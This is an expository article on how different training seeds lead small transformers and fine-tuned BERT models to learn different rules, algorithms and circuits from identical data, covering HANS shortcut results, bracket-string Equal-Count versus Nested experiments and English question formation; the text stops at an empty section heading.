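# Training-seed variation in the algorithms small transformers learn on identical data

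## What a training seed changes and what counts as a different algorithm

A transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a prediction from it. A training program, rather than a person, determines the procedure the network follows. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them, example by example, until the predictions come out right. Because the starting point is random, two runs of the same program on the same data end with different numbers, and sometimes with different procedures, even when both models score equally well on a test. Researchers study this mostly in small transformers on artificial tasks, such as checking brackets or doing modular arithmetic, because they can train hundreds of copies and occasionally work out in full how one of them gets its answers.

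### Inside a small transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, while in an artificial task it may be a single bracket or number. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) analyzed a typical small transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer, vectors of 64 numbers, and 104,448 adjustable numbers, called weights.

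Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one (the attention pattern), and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. If $X$ holds the residual vectors, one row per position, then head $i$ contributes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

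and the layer adds up the contributions of its heads. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ set the attention pattern, $W_V$ and $W_O$ set what the head copies, and $d_h$ is the head's width. After the heads comes a feed-forward block, which passes each position's vector separately through a row of neurons (256 per layer in McCann's model).

The model outputs a probability for each possible answer. The training loss is low when the right answers get high probabilities. For a small batch of examples, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

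### What the seed fixes and what it leaves open

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose output looks random but repeats exactly when started from the same seed. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, explains that the generator typically supplies the initial weights. It may also determine which examples go into each batch and which units dropout temporarily switches off during training. One seed often controls all of these, but an experimenter can use separate seeds. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained each of 18 configurations of a small transformer with every combination of five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the examples, for 15 runs per configuration and 270 in all.

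When the dataset is fixed, "identical data" means that two runs with different order seeds train on the same examples, each using every example once per full pass. But their first steps average over different batches, and each later step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the runs' weights diverge. In some experiments, a program generates new examples throughout training. Runs with different seeds then share only that program, so their data is "identical" in a weaker sense.

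Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) applies this point to neural networks. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many cores, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out that this source of variation has no seed. In the GPU library they tested, a user can only switch the variation off, which reduces speed by about 15%. Such switches work within one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling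 Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

Surprisingly small differences between training runs can lead to different final models. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of an image classifier for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.7% of the test images when only their initial weights differed, 10.6% when only data order differed, and 10.5% when only GPU rounding differed. When they changed a single weight by the smallest step the number format allows, the final models still varied roughly as much. In one such pair, the models' accuracies were ten percentage points apart after three passes through the data but ended at 90.0% and 90.12%.

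It is less clear when in training this sensitivity fades. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, nudged one of two otherwise identical copies and then trained both with the same randomness. Changing one weight early in training was enough to make the copies diverge, but the same change had far less effect later. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline, with randomness introduced only after 50 of 500 passes still producing nearly the full spread in accuracy. The two results are not directly comparable, because one experiment used a single nudge and the other used lasting noise. The measurements also differed, since Kwok and colleagues used the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two models' weights. Neither measurement shows whether two models compute their answers differently. Both do show that seeds 1 and 2 are no more alike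 than seeds 1 and 900.

### Why the data can leave the rule open

Suppose a model is trained to return the largest number in a list, and every training list is in ascending order. The rules "return the largest" and "return the last" give the same answer on every such list. They can differ only on unsorted lists, such as 3, 9, 4, where the first rule gives 9 and the second gives 4. Ascending lists are in-distribution (ID) here, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Unsorted lists are out-of-distribution (OOD), a kind of input that training left out.

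If two functions $f$ and $g$ satisfy $f(x)=g(x)$ for every input $x$ that the data source can produce, they have the same loss on every training set and the same accuracy on every test set from that source. More data from the source therefore cannot distinguish them. Which one a run learns depends on everything else, including the architecture, the optimiser's settings, the initial weights and the order of the examples, and the two need not be equally likely.

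D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than independent equations, such as $x+y=10$ alone. They distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor a bad shortcut, such as using surgical ink marks around skin lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. One would expect that failure to affect all runs in the same way, whereas underspecification shows up as differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in vision, medical and language systems by changing little more than the seed.

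Small artificial tasks make the cleanest test of whether two seeds learned different algorithms. Two image classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on a tenth of familiar images, so a disagreement on unfamiliar images is hard to interpret. If two small transformers label every input from the training distribution correctly, their answers can differ only on inputs outside it. Li and colleagues built their bracket data on this principle, so that a counting rule and a nesting rule fit it equally well.

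### Rule, algorithm, circuit and timing

Models can differ in more than their answers. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, and used a cash register as the example. The computational level covers what the device does and why; a cash register adds prices. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes to reach the total. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many procedures add correctly, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

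Three of the four differences between training runs fit this scheme.

| Two runs differ in | What is different | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| rule | the output for some inputs, perhaps only OOD ones | computational |
| algorithm | the intermediate quantities on the way to the output | algorithmic |
| circuit | the heads, neurons and weights that carry out the steps | implementational |
| timing | the point in training at which a mechanism (an algorithm together with its circuit) appears | none |

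Marr's scheme has no place for timing because it describes a finished device. It also fits loosely at the computational level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) begins its computational analysis from the training objective, but runs that differ only in seed share the same objective. A difference in rule between them therefore has to mean a difference in the function each model actually computes. "Implementation" here refers to heads and weights, not to the GPU.

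Two algorithms can reach the same answer with the same number of operations but differ in their intermediate values and in how many steps must run in sequence. For example, a clerk who adds 7, 2, 5, 8, 1, 3, 9 and 6 from left to right gets 9, 14, 22, 23, 26, 35 and finally 41. A clerk who adds neighbours in pairs gets 9, 13, 4 and 15, then 22 and 19, then 41. Both do seven additions. The first clerk must do them one after another, but the second could finish in three rounds with enough helpers. This difference matters in a transformer because the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another.

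Both clerks follow the same rule, so their totals will match on any list of numbers. To tell them apart, an observer has to find their partial sums. Only the clerk who adds from left to right gets 26, the sum of the first six numbers, and only the clerk who adds in pairs gets 19, the sum of the last four. Both methods produce 22, so finding it on the scratch paper wouldn't show which one was used.

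Two offices that both add numbers in pairs can still differ in other ways. In one office, Ann may add the first pair and Bob the second, while in the other they swap. This is a difference in circuit, because the algorithm is the same but different people carry out each part. One office may learn the method in its first week and the other in its fifth, which is a difference in timing. If every practice sheet had only positive numbers, one office may also have learned to ignore minus signs. This is a difference in rule, and it goes unnoticed until a negative number, such as a refund, comes in.

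Models that follow different rules must use different algorithms, and models that use different algorithms must have different circuits. But different circuits can implement the same algorithm, and different algorithms can follow the same rule, so two models giving the same answers is only weak evidence that they work the same way internally.

How finely to describe an algorithm is partly a choice. A clerk who adds numbers in pairs from the right does something slightly different from one who starts at the left, and whether they use the same algorithm depends on the purpose of the description. Researchers have disagreed over this question for networks that learn modular addition.

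### Differences in weights that change nothing

Some differences between two sets of weights do not change the function they compute. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their order does not matter. The order of neurons in a feed-forward block does not matter either, as long as each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. A layer the size of McCann's, with 4 heads and 256 neurons, therefore has 4! × 256! orderings that all compute the same function.

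The residual stream has a continuous freedom of the same sort. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out the conditions. Rotate every residual vector by an orthogonal matrix $G$, which turns $X$ into $XG$. Then put $G^\top$ in front of each matrix $W$ that takes its input from the stream:

$$(XG)(G^\top W)=XW.$$

Rotating the residual stream by a matrix $G$ leaves every output the same if all the weights that touch the stream change to match. Each matrix that writes to the stream is followed by $G$, so that its updates arrive in the new coordinates, and each matrix that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation. The transformer also rescales its vectors by their size between layers. Rotation doesn't change their size, so it doesn't affect this step once the learned scaling factors are folded into the next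 matrix. McCann found that independently trained models differ by what looks like a random rotation, and several comparison methods correct for one before comparing anything else.

Two circuits should count as different only if renumbering or rotation cannot turn one into the other. McCann first sketched by hand how a two-layer transformer could process brackets, using the first head of the first layer to count nesting depth. In the trained model, the third head did this. Renumbering the heads removes that discrepancy, so it doesn't count. The sketch also needed only three heads, whereas an automated search for the components that matter kept six of the trained model's eight, and no renumbering or rotation can remove that difference.

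### The universality hypothesis

The opposite expectation, that training produces much the same internals every time, is called universality. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed it as one of three claims about neural networks: "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image models, where curve detectors appeared in several architectures. If the claim holds strongly, researchers could catalogue features once, in something like a periodic table. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one and start again with each new version.

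In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share common principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. The networks they trained to multiply elements of mathematical groups supported only the weak form.

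Changing only the seed is the least demanding test of strong universality, because the architecture, data and training settings stay the same. If circuits differ even then, they can hardly be the same across laboratories and model families. Finding the same circuit across seeds would prove much less, since a different architecture might never develop it. Seed variation also matters in practice because an explanation of one trained model may be false of another that differs only in its seed. A researcher who has analyzed a single model therefore needs to examine other seeds before drawing conclusions about what the architecture and data produce.

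*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies in which networks with different initial weights, widths and even architectures learned similar internal representations. This is evidence for sameness, but it isn't conclusive. Olah and colleagues had already warned that two features can correlate closely and still be different, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies. The findings on circuits gathered in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) are mixed.

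Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared small language models trained from different seeds, using 50 seeds for most architectures. They matched each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of each sibling, since equivalent heads may be numbered differently. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream varied much less between siblings, but they scored it with a different measure that ignores rotations, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable. A first-layer head in such a model very probably has a counterpart in its siblings, but it is much riskier to assume this for a head from the middle layers.

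## Fine-tuned BERT models with equal test scores and different syntax

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT with different seeds. The copies scored almost the same on an ordinary test, but on sentences where grammar and simple word matching give different answers, some were wrong nearly every time and others were right more than half the time.

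The model was BERT, a transformer from Google. The version they used has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as McCann's bracket model. Its training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small output layer, called a classifier, and trains the whole network further on one task.

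All 100 runs started from the same published pretrained weights. The seed changed only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the fine-tuning examples. A classifier that takes in 768 numbers and scores three labels has about 2,300 weights, so only about 0.002% of the model's weights differed between runs at the start.

### Natural language inference and three shortcuts

The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Living in a town neither entails nor rules out owning a house there, so that pair is neutral.

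The training examples came from MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). McCoy, Min and Linzen measured in-distribution accuracy on MNLI's "matched" development set, whose premises come from the same genres as the training pairs.

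They measured out-of-distribution accuracy on HANS, a test set from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). HANS targets three shortcuts that usually give the right answer on MNLI.

| Shortcut | Rule | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor |
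| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

In the first pair, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the lexical overlap rule returns "entailment". A reader who keeps track of subject and object sees that the doctor did the visiting and that the lawyer may never have visited anyone. The right answer is therefore "non-entailment", the label HANS uses for both neutral and contradictory pairs. A model that gets this pair wrong has given the same answer as the overlap rule, but it may still have detected the word order.

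HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half, so a model that always follows them scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other. Random guessing scores 50% on both. Crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so people find the sentences fairly hard but don't favor the shortcut answers.

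MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 training pairs that support lexical overlap and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not". Unlike the ascending lists, which cannot separate "largest" from "last", MNLI can separate the overlap shortcut from the correct rule, but only about one training pair in 1,500 does so.

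### Results of the 100 runs

On MNLI, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

Even the small spread in scores may be partly due to chance in which examples the test includes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned the same size of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that accuracy on the distribution the test examples came from varied by only 0.21 points.

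On HANS, the models differed mostly in one category, the lexical overlap pairs on which the shortcut fails. The models' overall accuracy in this category, which has five sentence types, ranged from 5% to 55%.

| Type | Example | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
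| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The subject-object swap requires the least knowledge of grammar of the five, and accuracy on it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. In their earlier paper, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT and reported 0% accuracy on this swap. With another seed, they might have reported 50% and drawn a milder conclusion about BERT.

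The models behaved similarly on most of HANS. Where the shortcuts give the right answer, every run scored at least 93% in each of the three categories. The runs scored between 1% and 14% where the subsequence shortcut fails, and between 3% and 24% where the constituent shortcut fails. On sentences such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", no run rejected the conclusion that the athletes saw the author more than 3% of the time. One large spread does not show in the category averages. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% on sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", where the hypothesis is that the senators ran.

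McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that the loss has many local minima (low points from which every small step leads uphill) that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested whether sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around a solution, could identify the better minima in the same models. Sharpness did not predict accuracy on HANS.

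### Earlier experiments on recurrent networks

Three experiments from 2018 had already shown large differences between seeds in recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. These networks process a sequence one item at a time and update a running memory.

In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks to replace each input symbol with three symbols from that symbol's own output alphabet. The training inputs had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. All 50 networks scored above 99.7% on new inputs of that kind, but their scores on inputs of 11 to 15 symbols ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%.

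The networks that did better on long inputs tended to do worse on repeated symbols (correlation −0.71). The network that scored 97.6% on long inputs had the lowest score on repeats, 45.7%, while the one that scored 0.15% on long inputs scored 98.55% on repeats. The seeds therefore can't be ranked on a single scale. Different networks seem to have picked up different accidental features of the training data.

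In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 networks to turn statements into questions, with 100 networks for each combination of six architectures and two artificial versions of English. The training questions fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main verb's auxiliary to the front". Some architectures nearly always followed one rule, while the behaviour of others varied with their initial weights. In one architecture, most networks rarely moved the main verb's auxiliary, but one moved it almost every time.

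The largest of the three searches had the lowest success rate. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 networks on lookup tables that turn one three-digit binary string into another, and on applying two tables in a row, with a few inputs held back for testing. About 2% of the networks got more than 80% of the held-back cases right, while the average accuracy was 19.6%. Liška and colleagues then retrained one of the most successful initializations and one of the least successful, 1,000 times each. The two sets of results looked alike, which suggests that the order of the examples, rather than the initial weights, determined whether a network succeeded at this task.

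All three training sets left out certain kinds of input by design. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed that seeds can matter as much with a large set of natural sentences that was not designed to be ambiguous.

### Replications and the pretraining seed

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, with ten seeds each. After adjusting for test-set size, they found that accuracy varied 6.6 to 18.5 times as much on HANS as on MNLI, depending on the model.

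They also asked whether individual answers flip separately or together. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of accuracy over $N$ examples then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i,C_j).$$

The first part is the variation that would remain if every answer varied independently. The second measures how far answers change together. For BERT on HANS, independent changes would have produced a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, but the actual value was 1.51. On MNLI, the two values were 0.18 and 0.24. So on HANS, changing the seed shifts whole groups of answers together, and these groups largely correspond to the templates.

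Neither experiment varied the pretraining. McCoy, Min and Linzen guessed that varying it would make the models differ even more, and Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained BERT from scratch with 25 seeds and fine-tuned each model five times. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, models with the same pretraining seed agreed on 88.3% of examples, and models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 81.9%. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. On MNLI, agreement fell from 93.6% to 90.1%. Disagreement grew by about 55% in both cases, but it was already higher on the unfamiliar HANS sentences.

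Variation across seeds also depends on model size. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) compared BERT models of several sizes on all of HANS, where always following the shortcuts scores 50%. The four smallest models, with 4 to 42 million weights, scored between 50% and 52% and hardly varied across seeds. The 110-million-weight model averaged 69% over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With a different training program, the same model averaged only 54% and varied by less than a point. Scores differed noticeably across seeds only when the model and its training let some runs get past the shortcuts.

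### From scores to strategies

It is tempting to conclude that some of the 100 models learned syntax and others learned word matching. The scores do not establish that. Suppose every model computes the same two quantities for a pair of sentences: a word-overlap score, fixed at 1 when all the words match, and a score $s$ for evidence that subject and object have changed places. It answers "non-entailment" when

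$$w\,s>1,$$

where the weight $w$ depends on the seed. If $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across the swap pairs, then a model with $w=0.5$ gets none of them right, one with $w=1$ gets half, and one with $w=1.5$ gets two thirds. That is about the range McCoy, Min and Linzen found, and it comes from a single procedure applied with varying strength. These models would still follow different rules in the strict sense, since their answers differ. But someone who took them apart would find the same steps in each.

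The scores are evidence against a clean split into two groups. The best run on subject-object swaps reached 66%, not far above guessing, whereas a model that reliably used syntax would score near 100%. On the lexical overlap category, the runs averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two tight clusters at 5% and 55% with that average would have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so many runs must lie in between. The runs could still form two looser clusters.

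Passives complicate both accounts. Every run correctly accepted "The tourists supported the authors" as following from "The authors were supported by the tourists" at least 99% of the time. But every run also accepted the reverse, "The authors supported the tourists", at least 96% of the time. So even the runs that did best on active sentences were not working out who did what to whom in general, but using something narrower that can't be identified from these scores.

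Evidence other than the scores is mixed. Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy on HANS fluctuate during training, which fits a drifting strength $w$ better than a choice made once. But Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that fine-tuned MNLI models fall into separate basins of the loss that match different strategies. The correlated answers on HANS fit either account, because raising $w$ would also flip the answers to many similar sentences together.

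Finding the relevant information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, either. McCoy, Frank and Linzen could identify the main verb's auxiliary from the internal vectors of networks that still moved the first auxiliary. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen made a similar argument about BERT. It does well on subject-verb agreement, so it very likely represents subjects, yet their fine-tuned model got every subject-object swap wrong. High scores can be misleading too. Liška and colleagues' successful networks seemed to treat the name of each two-table task as a single unit instead of using it to work out which two tables to apply.

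To tell whether the runs learned two different strategies or one strategy to varying degrees, a researcher would have to alter a model's representation of subject and object, then compare how much the answers change in a high-scoring run and a low-scoring one. Even finding that representation is a substantial project in a model with 110 million weights and a vocabulary of ordinary English. The shared pretraining is a further difficulty, because any mechanism common to all 100 models may have come from the weights they all started from.

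## Bracket strings and English questions: two rules that fit the same data

The BERT results were hard to interpret because MNLI contained some evidence against the shortcuts and all 100 models shared the same pretraining. Li and colleagues avoided both problems. They trained transformers from random weights to label strings of round brackets True or False, and chose the training strings so that two simple rules each label all of them correctly.

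### Equal-Count and Nested

Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string with $n$ symbols. The Equal-Count rule returns True when

$$o(n)=c(n).$$

The Nested rule returns True when

$$o(n)=c(n)\quad\text{and}\quad o(j)\ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j\le n.$$

The added condition means no bracket closes before it opens. Equal-Count depends only on the numbers of opening and closing brackets, whereas Nested also depends on their order.

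| String | $o(j)-c(j)$ after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | no |

The difference $o(j)-c(j)$ is the nesting depth. In `())(`, the depth falls to −1 at the third symbol, a closing bracket with no partner, and returns to 0 at the end. Equal-Count depends only on the final depth. A nested string always has equal counts, so there is no fourth kind of string.

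The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols, half labelled True and half False, and each model went through it five times. To make the False examples, Li and colleagues generated random strings and threw away any with equal numbers of `(` and `)`. Strings like `())(` therefore never appeared in training, and Li and colleagues used them as the OOD test.

OOD accuracy here is the share of these strings that a model labels False, as the Nested rule does. A model that follows Equal-Count scores 0%, and one that follows Nested scores 100%. Calling this "accuracy" is only a convention, since nothing in the training data makes False the right answer.

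### What the 270 models learned

The 270 models had one, two or three layers, one of two widths, and one of three strengths of weight decay, with 15 runs for each combination. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that do little to lower the loss end up near zero. All the models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%.

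| Layers | Models | Exactly 0% OOD | 90% or more OOD | Where the runs gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 0% and about 55% |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | about 90% |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | widely spread, with the largest group near 0% |

In total, 66 models (24.4%) scored exactly 0%, and 28 (10.4%) scored at least 90%. A score of 0% means the model accepted every test string, however badly its brackets were nested. Only three transformers showed perfect Nested behaviour, rejecting every string. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same data. All of them scored above 60%, so none learned Equal-Count, which shows that architecture can rule out a rule that fits the data.

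The group near 55%, which was unexpected, consists of one-layer models trained without weight decay. They label an unfamiliar string True if it starts with an opening bracket and False if it starts with a closing one, a heuristic that Li and colleagues call First-Symbol. These models give nearly identical answers on individual strings, so their similar scores are not a coincidence.

The figure of 55% comes from the makeup of the test set. Among all strings with $m$ opening and $m$ closing brackets, half start with a closing bracket, and a fraction $1/(m+1)$ are nested. A nested string can't start with a closing bracket, so removing the nested strings raises the share that do to

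$$\frac{1/2}{1-\frac{1}{m+1}}=\frac{m+1}{2m}.$$

For strings of 20 symbols, which is about the average length, $m=10$ and the share is 55%.

First-Symbol would get only about 75% of familiar strings right, because every True string starts with an opening bracket but so do about half of the False ones. The models in this group must therefore also compare the counts in some way. A single rule could cover both familiar and OOD strings by returning True if the counts match and the first symbol is an opening bracket. It is the same as the Nested rule with the depth check applied only at the first position. This rule fits all the training data, and on the OOD strings, where the counts always match, the first symbol alone decides the answer. Li and colleagues designed their data around two rules, but the data also fit others, and some runs learned one of these.

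Li and colleagues suspect that First-Symbol is left over from early training. Most one-layer models seem to go through a First-Symbol phase, and those trained with weight decay later leave it. The researchers call the mechanism behind First-Symbol a vestigial circuit, meaning one that a model uses early in training but no longer needs for its task. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* raises the same possibility, on the grounds that networks are much simpler early in training than later. Weight decay would remove such a circuit because nothing in the training loss keeps its weights from shrinking.

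The early phase is supported by less evidence than the final behaviour. Li and colleagues saved each model at only five points in training. Between those points, they inferred that a model was following First-Symbol when it scored near 55%. Deeper models also scored near 55% at some point in training, but their saved copies did not follow First-Symbol.

### Separating the seed from the settings

Across all 270 models, OOD accuracy has one peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. Much of this contrast comes from depth, since 61 of the 66 models at exactly 0% have one layer. The two peaks alone are therefore not evidence that seeds matter.

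Weight decay also strongly affects which rule a model learns. All 60 one-layer models trained with it learned Equal-Count. All 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay leaned towards Nested. In these settings, a researcher who compared seeds would conclude that the rule is fixed. Li and colleagues found that width had no significant effect at any depth.

In the other five combinations of weight decay with two or three layers, the outcome depended on the seed, with some runs scoring above 50% and others below. Three-layer models varied most. One-layer models without weight decay also varied, and only some followed First-Symbol.

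To compare the two sources of randomness, Li and colleagues fixed either the initial weights or the data order, varied the other across three seeds, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest OOD accuracy. The gap was often at least 10 percentage points, and the largest gap for each source was over 90 points. Two models can therefore start from identical weights, train on the same 200,000 strings in different orders, and end up following nearly opposite rules. Overall, the two sources had similar effects. In Liška and colleagues' lookup-table experiment, by contrast, the order of the examples seemed to matter and the initial weights did not. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) also changed the share of models that learned each rule by reweighting the bracket strings.

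Runs also differed in when they settled on a rule. They could settle on Equal-Count as soon as they had mastered the familiar strings, but settling on Nested usually took much longer. Li and colleagues counted a run as settled once its OOD accuracy stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all of the remaining training. Only 53% of the transformers met this criterion.

Other bracket tasks leave less doubt about the rule. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used strings with 20 or more types of bracket, in which each closing bracket must match the type of the most recent unclosed one. Their two-layer models predicted the next symbol and usually found the matching bracket with a single attention head in the second layer. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that head's attention to the matching bracket, accuracy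 on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points. But one additional seed reached similar accuracy with a qualitatively different circuit, so the seed can affect how a model computes the answers even when the data determine what they are.

### Which auxiliary moves to the front

English questions offer a similar choice between two rules. A speaker turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. If the statement has two auxiliaries, the speaker could move the first one or the one that belongs to the main clause.

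| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the first statement, the relative clause ("that do wait") follows the main verb, so both rules move "does". In the second, the relative clause ("who doesn't sing") comes between the subject and its verb, so moving the first auxiliary produces an ungrammatical question.

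The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like the second one, yet always learn the rule based on the main clause. He concluded that they have an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to test whether a learner without such a preference could find the same rule. Their training questions had no relative clauses on the subject, so they added a second task, copying statements, to expose the networks to such subjects. For the unfamiliar questions, they scored only the first word because the rest often contained unrelated mistakes.

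The first results for transformers showed almost no effect of the seed. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained ten transformers with different seeds. The models' median score on the unfamiliar questions was 0.03%, with virtually no variation, because they moved the first auxiliary in nearly every answer.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with ten seeds at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers. At the best depth, average accuracy on unfamiliar questions was still below 40% when performance on familiar ones levelled off, but it more than doubled with further training. They called this delayed improvement structural grokking. Most seeds eventually passed 80% at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest.

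The training objective may matter even more than the length of training. Petty and Frank trained their models to produce only the output sentence from the input, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word of both. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives, with five seeds each. Models trained to predict every word averaged about 75% on unfamiliar questions, with some seeds at 100% and others much lower. With the default settings, no seed reached 100% under any of the other four objectives. Petty and Frank's uniform results therefore came from their training setup, not from a general property of transformers.

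### Runs that commit and runs that oscillate

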